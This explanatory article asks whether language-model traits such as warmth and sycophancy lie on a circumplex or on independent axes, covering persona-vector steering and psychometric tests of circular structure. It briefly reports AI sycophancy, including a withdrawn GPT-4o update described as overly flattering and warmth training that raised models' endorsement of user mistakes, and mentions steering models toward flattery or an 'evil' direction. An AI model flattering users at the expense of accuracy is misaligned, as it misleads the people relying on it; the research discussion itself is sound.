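# Are the character traits of language models arranged in a circle or along independent axes?

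## What does it mean to say that traits lie on a circle or on separate axes?

A large language model can be warm or curt, deferential or bossy, and developers mostly try to set such traits one at a time, with a separate score or control for each. Personality psychologists often describe the traits that govern how people treat one another as positions on a circle, called a circumplex. Traits close together on the circle tend to occur in the same people, traits a quarter of the way round from each other are unrelated, and traits on opposite sides tend to exclude each other. If the traits of language models also lie on a circle, changing one trait changes others too, by amounts that depend on how far around the circle they are from it.

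Suppose a developer wants to make a model warmer without making it more sycophantic, where sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or deferring to a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives the example of a therapist model, which should be considerate of patients' feelings without blindly agreeing with them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update had adjusted the model's default personality and was "overly flattering or agreeable", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and said, in a statement quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

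ChatGPT's settings treat warmth as a trait that can be changed on its own. Users choose More, Default or Less for warmth and make a separate choice for enthusiasm. According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, choosing less warmth should not change the length or completeness of an answer. However, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that five models they trained to sound warmer also endorsed more of their users' mistakes. Warmth and sycophancy can therefore change together, but the study doesn't establish why. The answer depends on how the two traits lie relative to each other.

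### Traits as directions inside a model

In people, a trait is a stable characteristic, such as bravery or stubbornness, that others infer from how someone speaks and acts. In a language model, it is a tendency in the text the model produces, whether or not any feelings lie behind it. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent.

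A persona is a whole character with many traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis* that developers first train a model to predict text of every sort, which enables it to continue the speech of many different characters. Further training then makes one of these characters, a helpful assistant, the default. The model can still slip out of that role, so its traits are less fixed than a person's.

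Traits and personas affect a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model whose inner workings anyone can inspect, each list contains 3,584 numbers. One can think of each list as a point in a 3,584-dimensional space, and of the difference between two lists as an arrow from one point to the other.

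The persona-vector method, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, finds the arrow for a trait. Anthropic's summary of that work, *Persona vectors* (2025), describes an automated procedure that needs only the trait's name and a description of it.

1. The researcher writes down the trait, say sycophancy, and what it means.
2. The pipeline generates prompts that draw out opposing behaviour, so that the model gives sycophantic answers to some and non-sycophantic answers to others.
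3. While the model writes, the researcher records its activations and averages them, which yields one typical list of numbers for answers that show the trait and another for answers that do not.
4. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the trait direction. Whatever the two sets of answers have in common (grammar, subject matter, the fact of being an answer at all) largely cancels out.
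5. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction to the activations during generation. A positive multiple should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it.

If *a* is the average activation with the trait and *b* the average without it, the trait direction is *v* = *a* − *b*, and steering replaces each activation *x* with *x* + *αv*, where the number *α* sets the strength. Steering also checks the earlier steps by testing whether the direction they produced affects behaviour. Anthropic's researchers made a model flatter its user by adding the sycophancy direction, and made it talk about unethical acts by adding the "evil" direction.

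In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to several hundred traits. For a scale such as joyful–miserable, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten scenarios in which people at the two ends would behave differently. For each end, they picked five fictional characters known for that quality and had Qwen answer three times for each combination of character and scenario, giving 150 candidate answers per end. A third model scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait, and the researchers discarded answers with middling scores. They then averaged the layer 20 activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, averaged the results over the answers for each end, and subtracted one end's average from the other's.

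To find a trait's direction, Chen and colleagues subtract the absence of the trait, whereas Geng and colleagues subtract its opposite. Subtracting the opposite makes the directions for "miserable" and "joyful" exact opposites by construction, so their opposition is not evidence of how the model arranges traits. If a researcher extracts warmth and coldness separately, each against its own absence, the two directions could in principle be at any angle to each other.

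The usual measure of that angle is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. People who steer models care about these angles because the cosine gives a first guess at side effects. If a developer pushes activations a distance *d* along the warmth direction, their position along the sycophancy direction shifts by *d* times the cosine between the two. At a cosine of 0.5, a push towards warmth also moves the activations half that distance towards sycophancy. This calculation covers only the geometry, and the model's later layers may respond in some other way.

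### The interpersonal circle

The best-known circumplex in personality psychology is the interpersonal circle, which covers social behaviour. Its horizontal axis runs from cold to warm and its vertical axis from submissive to dominant. Psychologists measure angles counter-clockwise from the warm end and usually divide the circle into eight sectors of 45 degrees, called octants, each with a two-letter code. Yik (2010), in *Affect and interpersonal behaviors*, lists the codes and notes that the division into eight is arbitrary. The last column below uses names from a questionnaire about interpersonal problems, as given in *Driven or lacking access*, so they describe each style in excess.

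| Octant | Centre | Blend | Problem in excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LM | 0° | warm | self-sacrificing |
| NO | 45° | warm-dominant | intrusive/needy |
| PA | 90° | dominant | domineering/controlling |
| BC | 135° | cold-dominant | vindictive/self-centred |
| DE | 180° | cold | cold/distant |
| FG | 225° | cold-submissive | socially inhibited |
| HI | 270° | submissive | non-assertive |
| JK | 315° | warm-submissive | overly accommodating |

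A trait at angle *θ* on the circle is a blend of cos *θ* parts warmth and sin *θ* parts dominance, so a trait in the middle of the warm-submissive octant has 0.71 of warmth and −0.71 of dominance. *Are Online Social Experiences Associated With General Interpersonal Problems?* quotes one questionnaire item for that region, "I let other people take advantage of me too much". Sycophancy might plausibly belong there too, but placing it there would need evidence.

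In *Interpersonal Personality Measures Show Circumplex Structure Based on New Psychometric Criteria*, Acton and Revelle (2002) report that one standard questionnaire places "enthusiastic" in octant NO of the circle, next to warmth. If models resemble people in this respect, a user who turns up enthusiasm in one of OpenAI's separate menus should also get some extra warmth.

### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

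The words "independent" and "circular" can refer to at least four different arrangements of traits, and evidence against one is often not evidence for another.

Under *simple structure*, traits cluster near a few axes and few lie in between. In its perfect form, as Acton and Revelle describe it, each trait is related to only one underlying factor. Kind, friendly and considerate might all reflect warmth, while forceful and assertive reflect dominance. Traits then correlate strongly within a cluster and hardly at all between clusters. This is a weaker claim than saying that every trait has its own axis, as a panel of separate controls assumes. Kindness and friendliness would share an axis here, so a developer could not raise one while holding the other constant.

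In a *circumplex*, traits spread around a plane and the correlation between any two depends only on the angle between them. In the ideal case, the correlation equals the cosine of that angle, which is 0.71 for neighbouring octants, 0 for traits 90 degrees apart, −0.71 at 135 degrees and −1 for opposites. Acton and Revelle call positions between the axes a defining feature of the circumplex that simple structure excludes. Traits that keep their circular order but have uneven gaps, or lie at uneven distances from the centre, form a quasi-circumplex. There are formal tests for these properties, since a plot that looks round is weak evidence.

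Traits can also be correlated without any circular order. The most common reason is a general factor, which is a component that all the traits share. Suppose the traits share only one such factor, and it accounts for half of the variation in each. After the scores of traits that run the opposite way are reversed, every pair correlates at 0.5, so no trait is closer to one than to another. Often the shared component is how good or bad a trait sounds. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* investigates whether some questionnaires contain general factors just because their items are evaluative. Something similar may exist in models. Lu and colleagues extracted directions for 240 traits and found that the main line of variation among them ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. They interpreted position along this line as similarity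 to the default assistant.

A general factor and a circumplex can also occur together. Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, point out that correlations around a circle may range from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 when a general factor is present. The lack of a negative correlation between warmth and coldness therefore doesn't rule out a circle by itself.

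The remaining arrangement, and the one AI researchers are most likely to think of when they hear "circle", is a *single variable that runs around a loop*. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that some models place the days of the week in calendar order around a ring, and that two of them, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use the ring to calculate which day falls a given number of days after another. The ring may be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around it in equal steps and found that the model's behaviour changed little near each weekday and rapidly between them. Mentioning a time of day shifted a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven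 separate states arranged in a circle.

A loop like the one for days of the week, whether smooth or lumpy, differs from a circumplex. The day of the week is one variable, and a sentence about a Tuesday occupies one place on the ring. A circumplex arranges many variables, such as warmth, dominance and the traits between them, and a persona has some level of each at the same time. A persona with very little of any of them sits near the centre of the plane, a place that has no meaning on the ring of weekdays. Acton and Revelle note that circumplexes and simple structures both classify variables, while people may be scattered all over the plane. Finding a ring of personas in a model's activations would therefore not show that its traits form a circumplex, and the absence of such a ring would not count against one.

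### Axes, and the traits between them

A circumplex has two perpendicular axes, just as a two-factor simple structure does, so "circle or axes" is a slightly misleading description of the dispute. Both sides can draw warmth horizontally and dominance vertically, and agree that the two are independent. They disagree about whether the traits people care about, such as sycophancy, arrogance, tact or enthusiasm, lie on those axes or between them.

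If traits fill the space evenly, the choice of axes is a convention. Warmth and dominance are one possible pair. Yik and Russell (2004), in *On the relationship between circumplexes*, note that rotating the axes in the same plane yields extraversion and agreeableness, two of the "Big Five" personality factors. Under simple structure, traits form clusters, and axes that run through those clusters describe the data more neatly than any other rotation.

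A circumplex is also compatible with the idea that models represent traits as linear directions, which steering assumes. A direction at 45 degrees to the warmth axis is still a linear direction. Eight trait directions could fan out from a common centre like the spokes of a wheel and form a perfect circumplex, and each could still be extracted by subtraction and used for steering. Engels and colleagues similarly regard their weekday rings as linear in the sense that the rings lie within a flat, low-dimensional part of the activation space, although they don't fit on a single line.

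The circumplex claims that many traits share one plane, which is a strong claim about a language model. A plane has only two mutually perpendicular directions, while a space of 3,584 dimensions has 3,584. Every trait on a developer's list could therefore have its own axis, so if the traits share a plane anyway, that is a fact about the model that needs explaining.

How making a model warmer affects its sycophancy depends on how the traits are related. If sycophancy has its own axis, adding warmth doesn't change it. If a general factor of desirability links the traits, a warmer model should be *less* sycophantic, since people consider warmth a virtue and sycophancy a vice. Ibrahim and colleagues observed the opposite, although some other shared factor could still link the traits.

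If traits lie on a circle, the angle between two traits determines how much changing one changes the other. If sycophancy is pure submission, at 270 degrees, it is at a right angle to warmth, and a developer can make the model warmer without making it more sycophantic. A single case of two traits that move separately is therefore not evidence against the circle. If sycophancy instead sits at 315 degrees, in the middle of the warm-submissive octant, each unit of added warmth adds 0.71 units of sycophancy. The developer can cancel this within the plane by also adding one unit of dominance, which reduces sycophancy by the same amount. Orthogonalisation, a common remedy that alters trait directions until they are at right angles, gives the same direction if the developer uses it to remove from the warmth direction whatever it shares with sycophancy. The remaining direction points to 45 degrees,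 halfway between warm and dominant. With either method, the model becomes warmer and no more sycophantic, but it also becomes more assertive, even though the developer only wanted to make it warmer.

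## What evidence would show that traits form a circle?

These predictions hold only if the traits lie on a circle. Psychologists have often judged this by plotting the traits in two dimensions and looking at the result, which Acton and Revelle call the "eyeball test". The test is unreliable because unrelated traits can produce a round plot, and traits that do lie on a circle can produce a straight line.

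### Guttman's definition

Louis Guttman, who introduced the circumplex in 1954, defined it through the table of correlations between traits. In a perfect circumplex, according to TIBCO's *Example 8*, a page of documentation for statistical software, the correlations are equal along each diagonal strip of the table. For eight traits listed in circular order, the first row reads

1, *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃, *r*₄, *r*₃, *r*₂, *r*₁

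where *r*₁ is the correlation between neighbours and *r*₄ the correlation between opposites. Each later row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry going round to the front. Mathematicians call this a circulant matrix. It reduces the 28 correlations among eight traits to four numbers, because only the distance around the circle matters.

For traits to form a circle, their correlations must fall with distance around it, so that *r*₁ > *r*₂ > *r*₃ > *r*₄. Equal strips alone aren't enough, since eight unrelated traits also have them, with every correlation at 0. The correlations don't have to become negative. Guttman's own data covered six kinds of ability in 710 Chicago schoolchildren, and different abilities usually correlate positively. Other circles include negative correlations, and *A Note on Structural Models for the Circumplex* (Cudeck, 1986) proposed new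 models partly because an earlier one was unsuitable for them.

In the ideal case, the correlation between two traits is the cosine of the angle between them. This follows if a person's score on a trait at angle *θ* is *W* cos *θ* + *D* sin *θ*, where *W* and *D* are that person's warmth and dominance, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlation between traits at *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ is then cos *θ*₁ cos *θ*₂ + sin *θ*₁ sin *θ*₂, which equals cos(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂).

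Acton and Revelle translate the idea into geometric requirements:

- The traits need two dimensions and no more.
- Every trait lies at the same distance from the centre, which means that the two dimensions account for the same share of each trait's variation.
- The traits lie at even intervals, so some always fall between any two perpendicular axes.
- No rotation of the axes describes the traits better than any other.

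The correlation between two lists of scores is the cosine similarity of the vectors you get by subtracting each list's average from its scores. A researcher can therefore run most of the tests below on the cosines between trait directions in a language model. The exceptions are tests whose statistics depend on the number of respondents, because a table of cosines has no respondents.

### Eight traits, 45 degrees apart

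Suppose eight traits lie at the centres of a circle's eight octants, 45 degrees apart, and the correlation between any two traits equals the cosine of the angle between them. The first row of the correlation table is then 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71.

Principal component analysis, the usual way to find the dimensions in such a table, looks for the direction along which the data vary most, then for the direction at right angles to it that captures most of what remains, and so on. Each of these components has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variation it accounts for. One unit is the variation of a single trait, so the eigenvalues of eight traits add up to 8. For a circulant matrix of eight traits there is a formula for them, with *k* running from 0 to 7:

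*λ*ₖ = 1 + 2*r*₁ cos(45°*k*) + 2*r*₂ cos(90°*k*) + 2*r*₃ cos(135°*k*) + *r*₄ cos(180°*k*)

At *k* = 0, the sum is 1 + 1.41 + 0 − 1.41 − 1 = 0. At *k* = 1, it is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4, and *k* = 7 also gives 4. Every other value of *k* gives 0, so two equal components account for all the variance.

A different set of eight traits can have the same eigenvalues despite having a perfect simple structure. Suppose four are near-synonyms of warmth and correlate perfectly with one another, four are near-synonyms of dominance and do the same, and no warmth trait correlates with any dominance trait. Each cluster yields one component with an eigenvalue of 4, and the other six eigenvalues are zero. Adding noise doesn't separate the two cases. If a tenth of each trait's variance is random error, both sets have eigenvalues of 3.7, 3.7 and six of 0.1.

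A finding that two components explain most of the variation therefore supports a circle and a pair of clusters equally well. The components themselves don't distinguish the two arrangements either. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) explains that components with nearly equal eigenvalues can be arbitrary mixtures of more meaningful factors, and that the plane they span is easier to interpret than either component alone. With eigenvalues of 4 and 4, the analysis may return axes at any angle, whether or not the traits are in clusters. The spread of angles within the plane does distinguish the arrangements, because the circle has a trait every 45 degrees while the clusters occupy only two positions, 90 degrees apart.

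### What a general factor does to the circle

If a share *g* of each trait's variation comes from a general factor and the rest from the circle, the correlation between two traits is

*r* = *g* + (1 − *g*) cos(angle)

With *g* = 0.3, neighbouring traits correlate at 0.79, traits 90 degrees apart at 0.30, traits 135 degrees apart at −0.19 and opposite traits at −0.40. The general factor has an eigenvalue of 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, and the eigenvalues of the circle's two dimensions fall to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 each. There are now three substantial components, and the first two still form the circle.

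This changes once *g* exceeds one third, because the general factor then becomes the largest component. A plot of the first two components now has the general factor on one axis and only one of the circle's two dimensions on the other. Since all eight traits have the same amount of the general factor, they fall on a straight line, and the eyeball test fails even though the second and third components still form a circle. A careful researcher therefore examines the first three components. Yik and Russell examined three for eight interpersonal scales, found eigenvalues of 3.21, 3.00 and 0.60, and concluded that the small third component was not a general factor.

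The standard remedy is deviation scoring, also called ipsatising or centring, in which the researcher subtracts each respondent's average across all the traits from each of that respondent's scores. In the example, this removes the general factor exactly because the circular parts of the eight scores add up to zero. Deviation scoring made most tests for a circle more accurate in simulations by Acton and Revelle, who strongly recommend it. It can also create opposites that weren't in the original scores, which is a problem if the list of traits is lopsided.

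### Testing the order of the correlations

Hubert and Arabie proposed a test in 1987 that uses only the rank order of the correlations. Eight traits give eight pairs of neighbours, eight pairs at 90 degrees, eight at 135 degrees and four pairs of opposites. If the traits form a circle, every correlation at a smaller angle should exceed every correlation at a larger one, which gives 3 × 64 + 3 × 32 = 288 predictions.

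The correspondence index is the share of predictions that hold minus the share that fail, so it runs from −1 to 1. In *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture*, Locke (2019) built a questionnaire about how people treat one another at work and found that 283 of the 288 predictions held, which gives an index of (283 − 5)/288, or 0.97.

To judge whether an index is better than chance, the researcher shuffles the labels on the traits and recalculates the index. Tracey's 1997 program *RANDALL* gives the exact probability that a random relabelling would fit as well. It works on any table of similarities, including cosines. The number of traits limits how small that probability can be. Eight traits have 2,520 distinct circular orders, so a perfect result has a probability of 0.0004. Six traits have only 60, so the lowest possible probability is about 0.017.

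Correlations can look circular on average without fitting a circle clearly better than shuffled orders do. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, language models scored 1,636 Chinese occupations on six types of vocational interest, which psychologists usually arrange in a hexagon. On average, neighbouring types correlated most and opposite types least, as a circle requires. But the correspondence index was 0.653 with a probability of 0.136, meaning that roughly one random order in seven fit at least as well. The paper treats the circular gradient as descriptive only. It also notes that more than half of the occupations belonged to one type, which distorts the correlations.

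A more basic weakness of the randomisation test is that it compares the circle with random order, not with simple structure. Suppose the eight traits lie in pairs at the ends of a warmth axis and a dominance axis, with none in between. Of the 288 predictions, 192 hold, 96 are ties and none fail. The index is 0.67, which random relabelling would seldom match, so the test would favour a circular order even though all the traits lie on two axes.

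### Fitting a circle to the correlations

Michael Browne's model, published in 1992, does use the size of the correlations. It gives each trait *i* an angle *θ*ᵢ and a number *ζ*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for how well the circle describes it. The correlation between two traits is then

*r*ᵢⱼ = *ζ*ᵢ*ζ*ⱼ[*β*₀ + *β*₁ cos(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ) + *β*₂ cos 2(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ) + …]

where the *β* weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. The general-factor example above is a special case, with *β*₀ = 0.3 and *β*₁ = 0.7. The extra terms allow the correlation to fall with distance along some other curve than a cosine. Browne wrote a program called CIRCUM to estimate the angles and weights, and researchers can now fit the same model in R, a statistics language, with packages such as CircE and circumplex.

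Researchers usually fit several versions of the circular model. The strictest requires the traits to be equally spaced and equally far from the centre, and the others relax one or both conditions. If the strictest version fits poorly and a relaxed one fits well, the traits form a quasi-circumplex.

However, the version with free angles can fit simple structure perfectly by putting four traits at 0 degrees and four at 90. A good fit is therefore not evidence of a circle until someone has checked the estimated angles. Acton and Revelle found that Browne's method was stricter than their own about equal spacing but did not measure whether some rotations of the axes were better than others.

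Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good fit. The most common measure is the RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation), which is 0 for a perfect fit. By the usual conventions, given in the documentation for circumplex, a fit is adequate up to about 0.08 and poor above about 0.10, but the documentation warns that these limits rest on subjective judgement. Locke got values of 0.12 and 0.13 and called them acceptable under a looser limit of 0.13 for restrictive circumplex models.

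Even Guttman's own data are disputed. An exact test rejects a perfect circumplex for the six abilities (p = 0.008), and the statistician Karl Jöreskog wrote in 1978 that the data did not fit well. TIBCO calls that conclusion incorrect. With 710 children, an exact test can detect very small departures from a perfect circumplex, and the plausible range for the average error was only 0.021 to 0.064. TIBCO's reading seems better, because no real set of traits will form a perfect circle.

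### Testing the spacing and the rotation

Acton and Revelle tested ten numerical criteria on 384 simulated data sets, some with a circular structure and some with simple structure, and only five of the criteria worked.

One of the five, the Fisher test, measures how much the traits differ in their distance from the centre. A low value rules out a stretched ellipse, but it doesn't rule out clusters, because clustered traits can all lie at the same distance. The gap test measures the variance of the angles between neighbouring traits, which is 0 when the traits are evenly spaced. The result doesn't depend on which trait is where, so a circle with warmth next to coldness would pass.

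The rotation test squares each trait's coordinates on two perpendicular axes, measures how unequal the two squares are, and adds up the inequality over all the traits. It then turns the axes by a few degrees and repeats the calculation. If the traits form two clusters 90 degrees apart, the sum is greatest when the axes run through the clusters. It drops to zero when the axes are 45 degrees from the clusters, because every trait then lies midway between the axes. If there are eight evenly spaced traits, the sum is the same at every angle. The variance test works on a similar principle. The remaining test, the Minkowski test, gave almost the same results as the rotation test.

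The table compares four arrangements of eight traits. The gaps are in radians, so their variance is in squared radians.

| Arrangement | Largest eigenvalues | Correspondence index | Variance of gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even circle | 4, 4, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Even circle with general factor (*g* = 0.3) | 2.8, 2.8, 2.4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pairs at the ends of two axes | 4, 4, 0 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Two clusters at 90 degrees | 4, 4, 0 | 0.39 | 2.47 |

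Real data are noisier. In simulations with eight scales, Acton and Revelle report that after deviation scoring the gap test recognised only half of the circles, compared with 98% for the variance test and all of them for the rotation test. Without deviation scoring, each test recognised fewer than a third. The rotation test can also mistake three tight clusters 120 degrees apart for a circle, because they give the same sum at every angle. The gap test would distinguish them from a circle.

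The thresholds don't transfer from one study to another either. According to the documentation of the R package circumplex, the gap test value that almost certainly indicates a circle for raw scores is 0.01 with 64 or 128 traits and 0.35 with eight. The package doesn't interpret results for any other number of traits. In the documentation of the R function *circ.tests*, Revelle recommends comparing the results with simulated circles and simulated simple structures. He notes that no single test is enough to tell the alternatives apart, but that four of them together do it very well. A researcher studying a few hundred trait directions from a language model would have to run new simulations of this kind.

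### Choosing traits that fill the circle

Researchers can easily find a circle if they select items that form one. Locke started with 204 statements about behaviour at work, plotted each one on the first two components, and kept those that best represented each sixteenth of the circle. Few statements fell in the regions of high and low dominance, so Locke wrote 24 more. The final questionnaire has four statements for each sixteenth. The 283 successful predictions come from the same development data, so Locke then tested the questionnaire on new samples.

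Such selection is common. Wiggins built the Interpersonal Adjective Scales, a standard questionnaire, by what he called "trial and error". According to Acton and Revelle, he finished by comparing five sets of items and keeping the most circular. The revised version dropped some adjectives that also measured conscientiousness, which lies outside the plane. These are sensible ways to build a questionnaire, but the result doesn't show whether traits in general are evenly spread around the circle, or how many lie outside the plane. Testing a fresh sample of people guards against chance patterns, but avoiding the effects of selection requires a list of traits chosen without regard to the circle.

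The prompts used to extract trait directions from a language model can also create a circle artificially. Suppose a researcher extracts the direction for the warm-dominant octant by prompting a model to be "warm and dominant". If warmth and dominance are unrelated directions of equal length and the model simply does both, the result will lie close to halfway between them. Four such blends, plus warmth, dominance and their opposites, will form a circle of eight traits even though there are only two independent axes. Prompting for traits with their own names, such as "gregarious" or "arrogant", is a fairer test.

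### Flattening many dimensions into two

Eight unrelated traits can form a perfect circle on a two-component plot, even though they need eight dimensions. Their correlations are all 0 and their eigenvalues are all 1, so every choice of plane accounts for the same 25% of the variation. In one of those planes, the traits fall exactly 45 degrees apart, each at a distance of 0.5 from the centre.

The distance of 0.5 is a warning sign because it means that three quarters of each trait lies outside the plane. If the researcher then scales every arrow in the plot to a length of 1, the plot no longer shows this, and the Fisher test will give a perfect result whatever the data. Scaling the vectors in the full space before any projection is fine, because their length in the plane then shows how much of each trait the plane captures.

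Activations have so many dimensions that two random directions are almost at right angles. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, their cosine typically differs from 0 by less than 0.02. A two-dimensional plot can still place them on opposite sides, so a researcher should check the original cosines to see whether traits that look opposite in the plot point in opposite directions.

### Curves that are really lines

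Traits that vary along a single line can also appear on a curve. If each trait resembles only the traits near it, the first component runs steadily from one end of the line to the other, and the second contrasts the two ends with the middle. If *t* is a trait's position along the line, scaled to run from 0 to 180 degrees, the trait's coordinates are roughly cos *t* and cos 2*t*. Because cos 2*t* = 2 cos² *t* − 1, the traits lie roughly on a parabola.

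Diaconis, Goel and Holmes analyse the effect in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), where a map of legislators bends into horseshoes. They also cite a study of ecological factors across Belgium in which the horseshoe reflected little more than altitude. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect, after Guttman, who also introduced the circumplex. A list of traits running from very desirable to very undesirable could produce the same shape. One can tell a horseshoe from a circle by the correlation between the items at its two tips, which are the least similar pair on a horseshoe but would be close neighbours on a circle with the same outline.

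Principal components can also hide a ring. In *Beyond Explained Variance*, Marchetti (2026) reanalysed nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. An earlier plot of the first two components had shown clusters, but methods better suited to curved shapes revealed a ring with no evident clusters. The distances between the teeth supported this. When points are spread evenly around a circle, the cosines between pairs are concentrated near −1 and 1, and Marchetti found a U-shaped distribution of that kind. The ring consists of specimens rather than variables, so it isn't a circumplex, but the same check works on trait directions. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that methods like principal component analysis optimise particular statistical features, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

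### Opposites by construction

Traits can pass a test for circular order simply because the poles of each scale, such as joyful and miserable, are opposites. For example, the eight poles of four unrelated scales can be placed around a circle so that opposites face each other. Opposite poles correlate at −1 and all other pairs at 0. Of the 288 predictions, 96 hold, because each pair of opposites correlates less than every nearer pair, and the rest are ties. The correspondence index is only 0.33, but just one in 105 random relabellings does as well, so the randomisation test gives a probability of about 0.01 even though the traits occupy four separate dimensions. Extracting each pole against its own absence (joyful against not joyful, for example) avoids this problem, as does shuffling whole scales so that opposites stay together.

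Deviation scoring builds in opposition less visibly. It subtracts each respondent's average from their scores, so the scores must add up to zero. Suppose half the traits measure *A*, the other half measure *B*, and the two are unrelated but equally variable. Subtracting the average, (*A* + *B*)/2, leaves (*A* − *B*)/2 for one half and (*B* − *A*)/2 for the other, and these correlate at −1. With three unrelated, equally variable traits, each pair correlates at −0.5 after the subtraction, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. The three traits then lie in a plane, equally spaced and equally far from the centre, and would get a perfect score on the Fisher, gap and rotation tests.

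In the simulations behind Acton and Revelle's advice, every axis had as many traits at one end as at the other, so the averages cancel and deviation scoring does no damage. A list of mostly virtues or mostly vices lacks this balance. Ordinary principal component analysis of trait directions carries the same risk because it first subtracts their average. Skipping that step doesn't fully solve the problem, since a large general factor can hide a real circle, but researchers can report the cosines from both before and after the subtraction. The cosines from before it will show three unrelated traits at right angles to one another instead of 120 degrees apart.

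## Do human interpersonal traits form a circle?

The interpersonal circle is slightly older than Guttman's definition of a circumplex. In 1951 Freedman, Leary, Ossorio and Coffey arranged social behaviour around two axes, from dominance to submission and from friendliness to hostility. Timothy Leary developed the idea in a 1957 book. Following the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan, he held that people treat others in ways that protect their own self-esteem and avoid anxiety. He called each person's habitual ways of doing this "interpersonal reflexes".

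The group's questionnaire, the Interpersonal Checklist of 1955, has 128 items. Within each octant, the items range from healthy behaviour to its extreme. The warm-dominant items, for example, run from "helpful" to "spoils people with kindness". According to Acton and Revelle, nobody designed the Checklist to meet Guttman's conditions, and researchers only later recognised that his work applied to it.

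Jerry Wiggins gave the circle its modern statistical form in 1979. He found that Leary's eight traits were unevenly spaced around it and built a replacement, the Interpersonal Adjective Scales, from a large pool of English trait adjectives. An early version had sixteen scales, lettered A to P. Yik and Russell explain that merging neighbouring scales produced the eight octants and their two-letter codes. Wiggins also published a table of the correlations expected from an ideal circle, which later researchers could test against real data. In 1988 he and two colleagues cut the questionnaire from 128 adjectives to 64.

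### How well the questionnaires fit

Acton and Revelle's 2002 study is still the widest comparison, covering five questionnaires and seven samples. They first tested whether the scales formed a circle or a few clusters. The results of the rotation test, in which a value below 0.19 counts against clusters, supported a circle in all seven samples. The Checklist was just under the threshold at 0.18, and the other values were between 0.04 and 0.08.

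They then fitted Browne's model to measure how close the circle is to a perfect one. The table gives the RMSEA for three versions, and 0.08 is the usual upper limit for an adequate fit. The last row comes from *Bayesian and Maximum-Likelihood Modeling and Higher-Level Scores of Interpersonal Problems* (Weide, Scheuble and Beauducel, 2021), in which 822 people answered a German questionnaire.

| Questionnaire | People | Equal spacing and radius | Free spacing | Free spacing and radius |
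| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpersonal Checklist | 763 | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.093 |
| Interpersonal Adjective Scales | 716 | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| Interpersonal Adjective Scales | 187 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| Revised Interpersonal Adjective Scales | 474 | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.099 |
| Inventory of Interpersonal Problems | 616 | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.064 |
| Inventory of Interpersonal Problems | 1,381 | 0.092 | 0.067 | 0.077 |
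| Inventory of Interpersonal Goals | 318 | 0.131 | 0.077 | 0.053 |
| Inventory of Interpersonal Problems (German) | 822 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The strict version, with eight traits 45 degrees apart and equally far from the centre, has an RMSEA above 0.08 in every sample. Allowing unequal spacing improves the fit every time. Keeping the spacing equal but letting the distances from the centre vary helps much less in most samples, so equal spacing is usually the condition that fails. The RMSEA can rise again in the last column because it penalises each extra quantity a model estimates.

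How people's trait ratings depart from a perfect circle depends partly on who fills in the questionnaire. Among the 187 Oregon students who rated themselves on Wiggins's adjectives, letting the traits' distances from the center vary gave a better fit (0.081) than letting the spacing around the circle vary (0.098). Among the 716 Northwestern students who used the same adjectives, letting the distances vary hardly improved the fit. In a clinical sample of adolescents, *Psychometric properties of the Inventory of Interpersonal Problems (IIP-C)* reports an RMSEA of 0.131 for the problems inventory, with a plausible range from 0.079 to 0.182, which is too wide to tell whether the circle fits that group badly or quite well.

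Acton and Revelle nevertheless concluded that all five questionnaires had circumplex structure. That is a reasonable answer to their first question, since the scales clearly don't form two clusters, but their own figures for Browne's model suggest that the circle isn't exact.

### The dispute over Wiggins's adjectives

*Evaluating the Circumplexity of Interpersonal Traits and the Manifestation of Interpersonal Traits* (Gaines, Panter and colleagues, 1997) began the sharpest debate about how exact the circle is. The paper compared three models. The ideal model fixed each scale's relation to the two axes at the values for an exact circle. The quasi-circumplex model kept the circular pattern but estimated the values from the data, and the third model dropped the pattern.

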